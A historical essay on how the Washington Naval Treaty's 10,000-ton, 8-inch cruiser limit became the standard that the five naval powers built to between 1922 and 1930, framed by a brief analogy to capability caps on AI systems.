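# Treaty cruisers: how the 10,000-ton, 8-inch limit became a design target, and whether caps on AI would do the same

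## What the 1922 treaty limited and how ships were measured

Treaty cruisers were warships that navies designed to the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty allowed a cruiser at most 10,000 tons of displacement (the weight of the ship) and guns of at most 8 inches in calibre (the inner diameter of the barrel). The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it to end a race to build battleships. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number a navy could build. All five then built cruisers at or near the cap. Before the First World War the average cruiser had displaced less than 5,000 tons, according to *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US Navy.

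Some British admirals of the 1920s were sure that a maximum could become the level everyone builds to. In April 1927 Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, called the 10,000-ton figure the greatest mistake of the Washington Conference because it had enforced a standard for all future cruisers (New Zealand Herald, *Disarmament Question*, 1927). A few weeks later, at a naval conference in Geneva, Admiral Sir Frederick Field argued that nations always build up to the maximum size, as The Spectator reported. Neither man was a neutral witness, since both wanted smaller cruisers, which suited Britain. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) gave much the same account of the US Navy, which felt that it must have these ships because they were the largest allowed in their class and because other navies had them.

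A capability cap is a rule or design choice that keeps an artificial intelligence (AI) system below a stated level of ability. Because ability is hard to measure in advance, a cap may instead limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Similarly, the negotiators of 1922 limited tonnage and gun caliber instead of fighting power.

### What cruisers did

The U.S. Naval Institute article starts with the British naval theorist Julian Corbett, who argued that the battle fleet won command of the sea and cruisers then exercised it by stopping the enemy's merchant ships and protecting their own side's.

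Battleships carried the heaviest guns and the thickest armour to fight other battleships. Destroyers began as small, fast craft for fighting off torpedo boats, with too little range to go far with the fleet. Cruisers came between the two in size. They scouted for the fleet, raided or escorted merchant shipping, and represented their governments on distant stations, and most of these tasks required them to operate alone for long periods. Designers gave up protection to get speed and fuel, because a battleship shrunk to cruiser size would have been no use for this work. As Sims and colleagues explain, its guns could not have pierced a battleship's armour, its own armour could not have kept out a battleship's shells, and its shorter hull would have made it slower, with no gain in range.

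Hunting raiders took far more ships than raiding did. Captain F. H. Schofield of the US Navy gave the figures in a 1923 lecture to army officers, *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*. Ten German cruisers were loose when war broke out in 1914, and Britain needed more than a hundred vessels to run them down. One of the ten, the *Emden*, sank 68,000 tons of British shipping before it was caught.

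This gave Britain a reason to want many cruisers. In July 1927 the Press Association put the empire's sea communications at about 80,000 miles, with nine and a half million tons of larger British merchant ships on them at almost any time. The Admiralty wanted 70 cruisers, according to *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on the naval history site Naval Gazing. At 10,000 tons each, they would have totalled 700,000 tons, more than the treaty allowed for Britain's entire battle fleet. Britain could afford 70 cruisers only if most were small, and small ships would be adequate because the empire had fuelling stations along the main trade routes.

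The United States had few bases of that kind, and the treaty forbade it to build more in the western Pacific. Schofield told the same audience that there would be no real naval base nearer to the Philippines than San Francisco. American cruisers therefore needed bigger hulls to carry enough fuel. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, an efficient British cruiser needed 6,500 tons and an American one 9,000 or more, solely because the United States lacked spaced fuelling bases.

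Schofield also wanted size because an American captain who sighted a raider at dawn, just out of range, would need the speed to catch it and the guns to beat it. He was ready to give up nearly all armour to get both. A ship designed to outgun whatever it meets has to be judged against other ships, so its designers have no natural place to stop below the legal limit. For patrolling a trade route, a smaller ship can be enough.

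### The Washington Conference

Cruisers were a side issue when the Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921. The main concern was the cost of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan was building towards eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and the United States was talking of a fleet that would surpass the Royal Navy. Britain was nearly bankrupt after the war and could not simply outbuild them both, as Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) recounts.

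The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, wanted the naval arms race to continue for some time before it stopped. It proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes chose instead to stop the race at once, and opened the conference by proposing that the powers stop work on all capital ships under construction, lay down no more for ten years and scrap much of what they had.

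Most of this survived the bargaining. The final totals were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio among the three largest navies was 5:5:3, the same as the General Board's, at roughly half the tonnage. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but accepted 60 in exchange for the ban on new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific, the same ban that pushed American designers towards longer range.

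Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, set out the treaty's cuts to capital ships in an official report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922). The United States gave up thirty ships totaling 845,740 tons, including fifteen still under construction on which it had already spent 332 million dollars. Britain gave up twenty ships and Japan eighteen. As exceptions to the ten-year building holiday, Britain could build two new battleships immediately, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could start new ships from 1927.

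Hughes had wanted the same ratio for smaller warships. The British would not accept it for cruisers, so the conference instead limited the size of each ship, at close to that of the largest British cruisers of the day. Schofield warned against the popular belief that the treaty had ended naval competition, arguing that it had closed certain lines and "left the door completely open to competition along all other lines".

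### A cliff at 10,000 tons

The treaty limited cruisers through two short articles, neither of which uses the word "cruiser". The State Department's documentary series *Foreign Relations of the United States* printed both under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Article XI forbade the signatories to build or acquire any warship above 10,000 tons, except capital ships and aircraft carriers. Article XII forbade guns above 8 inches on any warship laid down from then on, except capital ships.

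A later part of the treaty defined a capital ship, for ships built after the treaty, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A 6,000-ton ship with a single 9-inch gun would therefore have counted as a capital ship.

A US Navy cruiser of 10,001 tons would have counted as a capital ship, and Article III allowed new capital ships only as replacements for old ones, on a fixed schedule. Under that schedule, the United States and Japan could not lay down any before November 1931, and Britain could lay down only two battleships. Even after 1931, the ship would have used up 1.9 per cent of the American tonnage allowance, or 3.2 per cent of the Japanese, despite being too weak to fight a battleship. France and Italy could lay down capital ships from 1927 and, as Salmond noted, divide their tonnage among as many hulls as they pleased.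 They could therefore have built a 10,001-ton cruiser sooner, but it would have used up a large share of either country's allowance, 5.7 per cent.

Below 10,000 tons, the treaty gave navies no reason to build smaller cruisers. A navy that built a 5,000-ton cruiser saved money but no treaty allowance, because the treaty set no total tonnage for cruisers. A tax that rose with each ton would have given designers some reason to stop at many different sizes. Under the treaty, only its budget kept a navy from building right up to the limit.

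A qualitative limit restricts the characteristics of a single unit, such as a ship's tonnage or guns, while a quantitative limit restricts the total that a party may hold. The 1922 treaty set both kinds of limit on capital ships and aircraft carriers, but only qualitative limits on cruisers.

| | Largest single ship (tons) | Largest gun | Total tonnage for each navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 16 inches | US and Britain 525,000; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 |
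| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 (two ships could reach 33,000) | 8 inches | US and Britain 135,000; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 |
| Cruisers | 10,000 | 8 inches | No limit |

The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. A limit would have given a navy that needed many ships a reason to build small ones, because each large cruiser would have left less tonnage for the others. The British government did not think this would be enough. In July 1927 the Foreign Secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, asked the House of Commons to compare ten cruisers of 10,000 tons with twenty of 5,000 (Hansard, 1927). The total tonnage was the same, but he thought naval experts would probably agree that the twenty smaller ships stood a poor chance in a fight. The result would be "nominal parity but real inequality", with the country that needed many ships at a permanent disadvantage. Field's remark about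 building to the maximum was also a reply to an American plan that included total tonnages as well as the 10,000-ton maximum. In 1930 the negotiators added totals and also split cruisers into two categories by gun calibre.

### Standard displacement

A limit in tons needs a rule for weighing ships, because the same warship can differ by thousands of tons between full and empty tanks. Navies had no common rule in 1921. According to Naval Gazing, the obvious course was to weigh each ship with an agreed fraction (all, two-thirds or half) of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and so carried much more fuel than an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean, for example. If fuel counted, an American ship of a given treaty weight would have had less weight left for guns, armour and engines.

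The compromise was standard displacement, which the treaty defined as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". This included all the ammunition, provisions, stores and fresh water for the crew that it would carry in war, but not fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). A ton meant 2,240 pounds, so the cruiser limit was 10,160 metric tons. Ships already complete kept the rating their own country had given them, and the new rule applied to all later ships.

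No ship put to sea in this condition, and ships weighed much more at sea than by the treaty measure. The French *Duguay-Trouin* class, authorised in 1922, displaced 7,250 tons by the standard measure and 9,350 tons fully loaded, according to Sims and colleagues. At the same ratio, a 10,000-ton cruiser would have displaced nearly 12,900 tons fully loaded.

The exclusion reduced the American handicap but did not remove it, because the larger hull needed to hold the exempt fuel still counted toward the limit. Naval Gazing judges that, other things being equal, an American ship would still have been somewhat weaker than its Italian counterpart. The definition also gave designers a reason to question whether a given item had to count, and American designers found at least one ingenious use for water.

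Each navy measured its own ships, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. Its rule that the signatories must tell one another the displacement and dimensions of new ships was in the section on replacing capital ships and aircraft carriers, so it did not apply to a cruiser that a government built for its own fleet.

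## 1921 to 1922: why 10,000 tons and 8 inches

The 8-inch limit was proposed about six weeks before the 10,000-ton limit. Hughes's opening plan of 12 November 1921, which the US Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), barred navies from replacing old cruisers and destroyers with ships whose guns exceeded 8 inches. The plan capped new battleships at 35,000 tons but set no maximum size for cruisers. Hughes meant to limit cruisers by total tonnage, and the 10,000-ton limit was raised only in late December, when the attempt to agree on totals was failing.

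### The totals Hughes proposed

The plan put cruisers, destroyers and flotilla leaders (large destroyers that led a group of smaller ones) into a single class. It allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each in that class and Japan 270,000, the same 5:5:3 ratio as for battleships. Submarines had a separate limit of 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan. Hughes reasoned that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a whole navy's strength, so the smaller ships should be in proportion to it. He left the French and Italian figures for later.

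Each navy could have divided its 450,000 tons as it liked, but larger cruisers would have left less for destroyers. At 5,000 tons each, the 70 cruisers that the Admiralty wanted later in the decade would have used 350,000 tons. That would have left room for 80 destroyers of 1,250 tons, which *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) gives as the average British or American size at the end of the war. At 10,000 tons each, 45 cruisers would have used the whole allowance.

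The plan required very little in the short run. Navies could finish every small warship they had laid down by 11 November 1921. A navy above its total did not have to scrap the excess until it began replacing old ships, and a navy below its total could build up to it.

A ratio suited battleships much better than cruisers. Hall explains that a battle fleet has to match or deter the enemy's, so two governments can both feel safe at rough parity. The number of ships needed to protect trade depends instead on the length of the routes, the number of bases and whether merchant ships sail in convoy. One navy's escorts also look like raiders to its rivals. Hall thinks the admirals and politicians who tried to calculate a requirement from all this were asking a question with no definite answer.

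### Britain and France refuse

Arthur Balfour, who spoke for the British Empire, accepted the capital-ship ratio on 15 November but wanted complete freedom to build cruisers and other smaller types, according to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*. France accepted its share of battleships in December, with a formal reservation that the same proportion would not apply to its smaller surface ships or submarines. A dispute over submarines then turned these two positions into a deadlock.

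Britain wanted to abolish the submarine because it took so many vessels to counter. Salmond reported that on average only nine or ten German submarines had operated near the British coasts at any one time, but Britain had needed at least 3,000 anti-submarine craft to deal with them. On 22 December Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of British submarines if the other powers would scrap theirs. None agreed. France, Italy and Japan regarded submarines as defensive weapons, and the American delegation's advisers wanted them to hold the islands in the Pacific.

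The British said they could not accept any limit on anti-submarine ships if submarines were still allowed. Douglas points out that such ships could include nearly every type of warship below the battleship and the aircraft carrier.

Around this time Winston Churchill, then a member of the British Cabinet, sent Balfour a secret dispatch, which Churchill revealed to the House of Commons only in 1930. In it he told the delegation to insist on freedom over the type and number of "all vessels under, say, 10,000 tons", even if this broke up the conference. The word "say" suggests that 10,000 tons was a rough boundary rather than a calculation of how large a cruiser ought to be. A size limit of 10,000 tons with no limit on numbers gave Britain almost exactly the freedom Churchill wanted.

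On 28 December, Albert Sarraut told the committee that France would accept 175,000 tons of capital ships but could not go below 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary craft, the United Press Association reported that day. (Douglas, citing the official record, gives the last figure as 350,000.) Under the battleship ratio, France would have received about 150,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers. It was asking for more than twice that, and for more than Hughes had offered Japan.

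Balfour answered that Britain reserved the right to build any auxiliary craft it considered necessary. The Japanese delegate, Masanao Hanihara, still preferred the American totals. Hughes concluded that the powers apparently wanted freedom of action, and the attempt to limit total cruiser tonnage was over.

Britain shares the blame for the failure to agree on cruisers, although an American delegate told reporters that France had destroyed all chance of agreement on submarines. Britain had asked for a free hand on cruisers six weeks earlier, before France had named any figure, and Churchill's dispatch shows how firmly the Cabinet held to that position. The French demand did let Britain present its own refusal as a response to France's.

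### The meetings of 28 and 30 December

The committee turned to the size of individual ships the same afternoon. According to the official message that the United Press Association carried, the delegations expressed approval of a resolution on tonnage and gun calibre but postponed it to consult their governments. Lee suggested extending the cruiser gun limit to aircraft carriers. The committee moved on to rules for submarine warfare, which it argued over into January.

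The cruiser resolution came back on Friday, 30 December. The official account, in the Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* (1922), covers it in only a few sentences and does not name who proposed 10,000 tons and 8 inches. Admiral Kato agreed for Japan. He added that the limits would be effective only if the conference also considered large merchant ships, which a navy could convert into cruisers in wartime. Hughes, in the chair, called the merchant ship question most important and said they could discuss it later. Admiral Acton agreed for Italy. The French were waiting for instructions, but France later signed the treaty with the others.

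The account gives no argument for 10,000 tons over 8,000 or 12,000. It also doesn't mention anyone asking how many such ships a navy might build.

The committee discussed aircraft carriers much more fully that afternoon, although Lee reminded members that carriers were still experimental. Acton wanted enough tonnage for two ships, so that Italy would always have one in service. Admiral de Bon asked for three for France, two in European waters and one for the colonies. Kato also wanted three, totalling 81,000 tons, while Hughes's plan allowed Japan 48,000. The committee gave Japan its 81,000 and raised the American and British allowances from 80,000 to 135,000, which kept the ratio the same.

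The delegates bargained over carriers because each navy was going to receive a fixed total. The cruiser limit gave them no such totals to bargain over, since it was the same for every navy and took no ships away. The Auckland Star's *Cruiser Maximum* (1922) has the cruiser limit in its headline but is mostly about carriers and submarines. It quotes an American spokesman describing the naval business as "just about through".

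### Did the limit protect the Hawkins class?

The usual explanation for the limit is that Britain wanted to protect its newest large cruisers, the *Hawkins* class. The ships' tonnage seems to fit this very well. Hansard records that in 1930 the First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, gave the House of Commons their standard displacements as 9,770 tons for *Effingham*, 9,800 for *Hawkins*, 9,860 for *Frobisher* and 9,996 for *Vindictive*, which was four tons under the limit.

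This fit is partly accidental. Alexander explained in the same answer that the ships had grown through alterations during building and in service. Their Navy List figure of 9,750 tons was the 1915 design displacement, measured by the older British method, and he put the standard equivalent at about 9,000 tons. A limit of 9,500 standard tons would therefore have covered the class as designed.

The *Hawkins* class did not need a high limit to survive, either. The treaty did not order navies to scrap existing cruisers, and Hughes's plan had already offered to let every navy finish those under construction. The conference could have set the limit at 8,000 tons and exempted the class in one sentence, although Britain might then have complained that it could never replace the ships with equals.

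The *Hawkins* class carried 7.5-inch guns, which is a bigger problem for this explanation. A limit based on these ships would have been 7.5 inches, but the 8-inch figure was in the American plan from the first day.

The *Hawkins* class probably mattered more through its effect on other navies. According to Hall, most cruisers in the major navies at the end of the war displaced 3,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The *Hawkins* ships were about twice that size, and the United States was already preparing to follow with large cruisers.

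### Cruisers on paper before the treaty

The American plans match the treaty better than the British ships do. This account of them comes from *British Cruisers* by Norman Friedman, a historian of warship design, as quoted in *AHC/WI*, a thread on an alternate-history forum. In January 1920 Admiral Mayo of the US Navy told a British officer, Frederic Dreyer, that a cruiser needed to be about as large as the treaty later allowed to carry enough fuel for the Pacific. That year the General Board recommended building thirty cruisers over three years, each of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The government was unenthusiastic, and even a reduced plan for five ships failed in 1921.

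So the US Navy had asked for 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns more than a year before the conference. This does not prove that the delegates copied the treaty's limits from the General Board, but the naval advisers behind Hughes's plan would have known what the Board wanted. Douglas credits the plan's basic idea, using existing strength as the measure, to Admiral William Pratt and Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy.

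Japan had announced four cruisers of more than 7,000 tons, the *Furutaka* class, though the British knew no details of them. In France, Admiral Grasset argued that because the Treaty of Versailles limited German ships to 10,000 tons, France should build 10,000-ton ships with 7-inch or 8-inch guns. France had not yet ordered any.

Dreyer, a gunnery specialist who had to recommend the British response, preferred 8-inch guns because he expected cruisers to fight at extreme range, where gunners correct their aim by watching for shell splashes. A 6-inch gun could reach 20,000 yards, but at that distance only the splashes of 7.5-inch and 8-inch shells were reliably visible. The 8-inch shell also pierced more armour and had a larger burst than the 7.5-inch, for a small increase in weight.

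His choice of gun did not commit him to a 10,000-ton ship. Friedman lists five alternatives that Dreyer put forward:

| Displacement (tons) | Speed (knots) | 8-inch guns |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31 | 8 |
| 8,500 | 32 | 5 |
| 7,500 | 35 | 4 |
| 7,500 | 32 | 4 |
| 7,500 | 25 | 4 |

Dreyer favoured a four-gun ship of 7,500 tons. The largest design would have countered the planned American cruisers, if Britain could afford it, but he feared that it would push other navies to build even larger ships.

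Other members of the naval staff wanted more. They asked the Director of Naval Construction, the head of British warship design, to consider a 33-knot cruiser of 10,000 tons and a second ship of up to 15,000 tons, preferably with 10-inch guns. He roughly estimated that the first ship would need about 12,500 tons to reach its speed and that the second would probably displace around 19,000.

The eventual limit of 10,000 tons was lower than some British staff officers wanted and higher than Dreyer thought wise. It matched the ship the US Navy had asked for and was well above what Japan had announced. No government had to cancel a cruiser to accept it. A limit of 7,500 tons would have done more to keep cruisers small, but it would have denied the US Navy the ship Mayo considered the minimum for the Pacific.

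### What the delegates expected

Nobody at the December meetings seems to have warned of a race to build cruisers at the limit, and there were some good reasons not to expect one. The war had left the navies with many light craft. According to Hall, the US Navy alone had about 200 ships in service at the armistice and another 200 under construction, most of them destroyers. Hughes assumed in his plan that some navies might already exceed their totals for cruisers and destroyers.

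The American surplus was lopsided, however. The building programme that Congress approved in 1916 included fifty destroyers but only ten scout cruisers, and the General Board thought the navy needed far more cruisers. But the government would not pay for five large cruisers in 1921, so it seemed unlikely to start a race to build them.

The delegates also had something more valuable to protect, the ratio between the navies. On 27 December Pratt advised Roosevelt to stop discussing submarines for a while and not to raise cruisers and destroyers until the submarine question was settled. "The ratio is the Big Thing of this conference," he wrote, and he offered to resign if the United States departed from it. Douglas reports that Pratt also warned against letting any navy have tonnage outside the ratio, because another might then claim the same. Reopening the cruiser totals would have invited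 such claims, starting with France. A limit on each ship avoided this risk because it did not rank the navies.

The people who did foresee trouble worried mostly about the size of cruisers. Dreyer called the French reasoning vicious because it would lead navies to build ever larger cruisers, until Britain could not afford enough of them. A 10,000-ton limit directly addressed that fear, but it did nothing to prevent a race to build more 10,000-ton ships.

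Hughes had argued against such half-measures in his opening speech, saying that competition would not be remedied "by resolves with respect to the method of its continuance". He was calling for an end to battleship building, but six weeks later his committee adopted a resolve of that kind for cruisers. Douglas quotes Captain Dudley Knox of the US Navy, who thought that leaving submarines unlimited might have cancelled out the limits on battleships and carriers. Douglas adds that limiting those two types made the unlimited ones, including cruisers, more valuable in war.

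## 1922 to 1930: five navies order cruisers at the limit

Japan moved first. In June 1922, four months after the treaty was signed, the *Mainichi Shimbun* reported a revised naval programme with four cruisers of 10,000 tons and four of 7,000, all carrying 8-inch guns. New Zealand's Grey River Argus repeated the report in *Japanese Navy* (1922). The smaller ships were of the *Furutaka* type, whose design Japan kept secret. The larger ones were the *Myoko* class. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, this class appeared in a programme of July 1922, before Japan had ratified the treaty, and was approved in March 1923. Military Wiki's *Myōkō class cruiser* dates the laying of the first keel, at Yokosuka, to 25 October 1924.

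In an estimate printed in Hansard, William Bridgeman, who ran the British Admiralty from late 1924, told the House of Commons that a 7,100-ton cruiser cost Japan 16 to 17 million yen and a 10,000-ton cruiser about 22 million. The larger ship therefore cost about a third more, but slightly less per ton (2,200 yen, against at least 2,250). As far as Bridgeman knew, Japan did not intend to start any more of the smaller type.

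### Britain builds for the dockyards

Britain's Conservative government had wanted to start eight cruisers. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government, which replaced it in January 1924, had campaigned for disarmament, but on 21 February its navy spokesman, Charles Ammon, announced five cruisers and two destroyers "in view of the serious unemployment". James Hudson, a Labour member, immediately asked whether this would lead foreign countries to lay down more cruisers. Ammon replied that the ships were largely replacements. Hansard records the exchange under the title *New Cruiser Construction*.

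MacDonald defended the plan the same evening (Hansard, 1924). The dockyards were due to discharge 2,250 men the next month and another 2,500 over the following year. He gave the life of a cruiser as 15 years. Ten British cruisers were already older than that, and 17 more would be within five years. Most of the newer ones had been built during the war for the North Sea and lacked the range to patrol trade routes. Leo Amery, who had drawn up the Conservative plan, said 52 cruisers would need replacing over ten years. That made five a year the normal rate, so only three of the eight cruisers in his plan went beyond it.

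Joseph Kenworthy, a Liberal and former naval officer, saw no military need for any of the new cruisers. He counted 37 modern British light cruisers, against about 20 Japanese, 10 American and 4 French. He also saw that the treaty might lead people to discount cruisers below the new limit, and said that surely it did not make every smaller cruiser obsolete.

He got no answer on that point. MacDonald told the House that the number of cruisers Britain needed, their type and the standard to build against were all still under study, and that the five ships settled none of these questions. But they did settle the type, since all five were 10,000-ton ships with eight 8-inch guns, the first of what became the County class. They replaced ships of an older County class, which, as Kenworthy pointed out, the navy had scrapped long before.

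Unemployment probably explains when Britain built the ships better than why it built them. A few weeks later Ammon said that, if money had allowed, the Admiralty would have asked to start the cruisers as soon as the old ones went for scrap (Hansard, 1924). Australia followed within weeks. On 27 March its Prime Minister promised two more cruisers, "each of 10,000 tons displacement", and the opposition quoted the promise back to him in parliament (Hansard, *House of Representatives*, 1925).

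### Congress approves eight

American designers had been working since 1919 on cruisers larger than their newest class, the *Omaha*, according to the ship-design archive Shipscribe. The US Navy lacked the money to build them. In 1924 Theodore Roosevelt Jr., still Assistant Secretary of the Navy, asked for 22 new cruisers with 8-inch guns at 11 million dollars each. He promised "a better lay-out than the new British cruisers", which annoyed a British commentator in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924).

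The navy's supporters made their case with foreign tonnage. In May 1924 an American committee published estimates of what each power was building, which it planned to use to persuade Congress. By its figures, which the Press Association cabled abroad, Japan had 178,065 tons of warships under construction, Britain 116,440 and the United States 64,496. The committee thought that the main competition was in light cruisers. (Before 1930 the term covered treaty cruisers too, since it set them apart from the old armoured cruisers.)

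The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938) records that Congress authorised eight cruisers and six river gunboats that year. Bridgeman told the Commons that by March 1925 Congress had voted money for only two of the eight cruisers, and that the navy had until July 1927 to start the rest (Hansard, 1925). Congress had therefore funded two cruisers, compared with Roosevelt's 22.

President Calvin Coolidge then tried to hold the programme at five cruisers. His budget message of December 1926 left out the last three ships on the theory, Time reported, that postponing them might bring the other powers to a new disarmament agreement. Congress added 450,000 dollars to begin them anyway, and Coolidge signed the bill on 2 March 1927, according to Hansard (1927).

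Coolidge was less consistent than this suggests. That same December, with his consent, the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee introduced a bill for ten more 10,000-ton cruisers, at 140 million dollars. The newspaper cable *The American Navy* reported that British and Japanese cruiser building since the conference had helped to convince the president. But on Christmas Eve Coolidge told reporters that the country should have a fleet adequate for its own needs, "rather irrespective of what some other country may be doing". He also said that two aircraft carriers, at about 45 million dollars, were nearly finished and would free money for cruisers (Coolidge Foundation, *Press Conference, December 24, 1926*, 1926).

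The bill for ten cruisers did not become law. After the Geneva conference of 1927 failed, Congress approved fifteen. *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) allowed up to 17 million dollars for each cruiser, including armour and guns. This figure isn't safely comparable with Roosevelt's 11 million, because American estimates of 1924 left out the armour.

### France and Italy

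France and Italy began with fewer ships. In December 1924 the Daily Express counted plans for eight American cruisers, six Japanese, six French and two Italian, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1924). In the same report, the American Captain Knox warned that the new ships would "make a mockery of the Washington Conference" by upsetting its ratios and bringing back expensive competitive building.

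Bridgeman told the Commons in March 1925 that France had five cruisers building and four projected, but only two of the five, *Duquesne* and *Tourville*, were at the treaty limit. The other three were the *Duguay-Trouin* class, much smaller ships with 6.1-inch guns. From then on France started one more cruiser at the limit each year. Italy laid down *Trento* and *Trieste* in 1925 and no others at the limit until 1929.

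France had refused limits on smaller warships at Washington because, Hall writes, it meant to keep a large fleet of them and a clear lead over Italy. Italy had been flattered to receive the same battleship allowance as France and wanted equality in other warships too. In 1927 it would consider joining new naval talks only if the Americans accepted Franco-Italian parity as the basis. By the end of 1930 France and Italy had each laid down six cruisers with 8-inch guns.

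### The second round and the position in 1927

Stanley Baldwin, back in office in Britain, announced a second programme in July 1925. He wanted two cruisers started in October, two more the following February and three a year after that. Hansard (1925) records that he described a peaceful world with no naval antagonism between great powers, and that he had cut back the Admiralty's earlier proposals. The yards started the first year's four ships late, two in 1926 and two in February 1927.

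Less than three weeks after Baldwin spoke, Tokyo newspapers reported that the Japanese navy was considering four more 10,000-ton cruisers over five years, according to a cable in the Auckland Star (*Japanese Navy*, 1925). The plan came too soon to have been a reply to Baldwin, and the navy described its new ships as replacements for old ones, just as MacDonald had.

By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers under construction, Japan had eight under construction or planned, and the United States had laid down two of its eight. These figures come from the historian William Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Hall, using a naval annual, gives the same British and American totals but ten for Japan. Eight is the better figure, since Japan went on to build eight.

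Cruiser counts vary because governments used the word "building" loosely. At Christmas 1926 Coolidge spoke of five American cruisers under construction, and the British government's return also listed five, but only the *Pensacola* had a keel. The table therefore counts 8-inch cruisers by the year the builder laid the keel, often a year or more after the government's decision.

| Year | British Empire | Japan | United States | France | Italy | Total |
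|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1923 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1924 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1925 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1926 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1927 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1928 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1929 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1930 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 50 |

Of these 50 ships, 44 were of the 10,000-ton type. The other six were the four smaller Japanese cruisers and Britain's *York* and *Exeter*.

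The six American cruisers laid down in 1928 had been authorised by Congress in 1924, three years before the failure at Geneva. Congress responded to Geneva by authorising fifteen cruisers in 1929, of which the yards had begun only three by the end of 1930. Braisted counts 23 American 8-inch cruisers built, building or authorised by February 1929, more than any other navy had, but work had not yet begun on most of them.

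In April 1930 the British Empire had 327,111 tons of completed cruisers less than 20 years old, Japan had 166,815 and the United States had 90,500, according to Hansard (1930). The American figure matches ten *Omaha*-class ships and two treaty cruisers, so the US Navy, which had argued hardest for treaty cruisers, had two in service eight years after the treaty.

### Why the navies wanted them

The most obvious motive was fear of meeting a stronger ship. In 1924 Sir George Thurston, a British warship designer, published a sketch of a cruiser within the treaty limits that could fire a broadside of 2,246 pounds, compared with 600 for a wartime light cruiser. (The Otago Daily Times garbled the details in its report, but nine 8-inch shells weigh about this much.) A captain with 6-inch guns who met such a ship would have to run. Britain lost the most because it had the most 6-inch cruisers. It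 could also arm large merchant ships as cruisers in wartime. It had five times as many of these as the United States, and 8-inch guns made them less useful too.

Fear of facing stronger cruisers led even governments that expected no war to order 8-inch ships. Once Japan had ordered them, a British 6-inch cruiser on a distant station might be outgunned, whatever Japan intended. The cheapest complete remedy was to build a ship with the same guns. A battlecruiser would have been more powerful, but the treaty barred almost all new ones.

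Some admirals also valued the treaty cruiser as the nearest thing they could get to a battleship. Braisted writes that the General Board and the British both ranked it second only to the capital ship. Hall argues that because battleships and carriers were limited, an American challenge to Britain had to rely on smaller ships, especially cruisers. Coolidge's remark about the carriers shows money moving the same way, from a limited type of ship to an unlimited one. It's harder to show that anyone planned to use the cruisers as battleships. They had far too little armour for that, and supporters in Congress and Parliament justified them mostly as trade protection and as replacements for older ships.

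Prestige mattered most between France and Italy. Smaller cruisers would have been enough for many Mediterranean tasks, since distances were short and both countries had ports nearby. But although both had accepted a limit of a third of Britain's battleship tonnage, they could still build cruisers as large as any British one, and Italy could match France ship for ship. Prestige is hard to separate from strategy, because each country also had reason to fear the other's 8-inch guns.

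Cruisers of treaty size were also easy to justify to a legislature. The American act of 1929 sets a price for its fifteen cruisers and makes them subject to the treaty's limits, but gives no tonnage. A minister asking for 10,000 tons could say that the powers had agreed on that size and that rivals were building to it, but if he asked for 7,000 he would have had to explain why the country's sailors should have something weaker.

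Politicians tried to limit the number of cruisers. MacDonald's government cut eight ships to five, Congress approved eight of the 22 Roosevelt wanted, and Coolidge tried to stop at five. These disputes were all about how many cruisers to build and when. Politicians seldom proposed smaller ships, although those would also have saved money. This is probably the best evidence that the treaty figure had become a standard by the middle of the decade. It is weaker evidence for the United States, which had wanted ships of that size before the treaty.

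### An American dissent in 1931

"Treaty Cruisers," published in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* in September 1931, mostly argued that the largest cruisers allowed were a poor buy. It granted that the navy felt it must have them because others did.

The article found no support for the treaty cruiser in the European experience of the war, in which light cruisers and battlecruisers had done well and the old armoured cruisers badly. An 8-inch cruiser had "no more eyes" for scouting than a smaller one. It was worse against a torpedo attack, because a 6-inch gun fired two to three times as many shells a minute. Its only advantage in raiding merchant ships was longer range. The only job left was hunting 6-inch cruisers on the trade routes, many of which were faster. The article called the treaty cruiser a hybrid that could neither catch a 33-knot light cruiser nor survive against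 a line of battleships.

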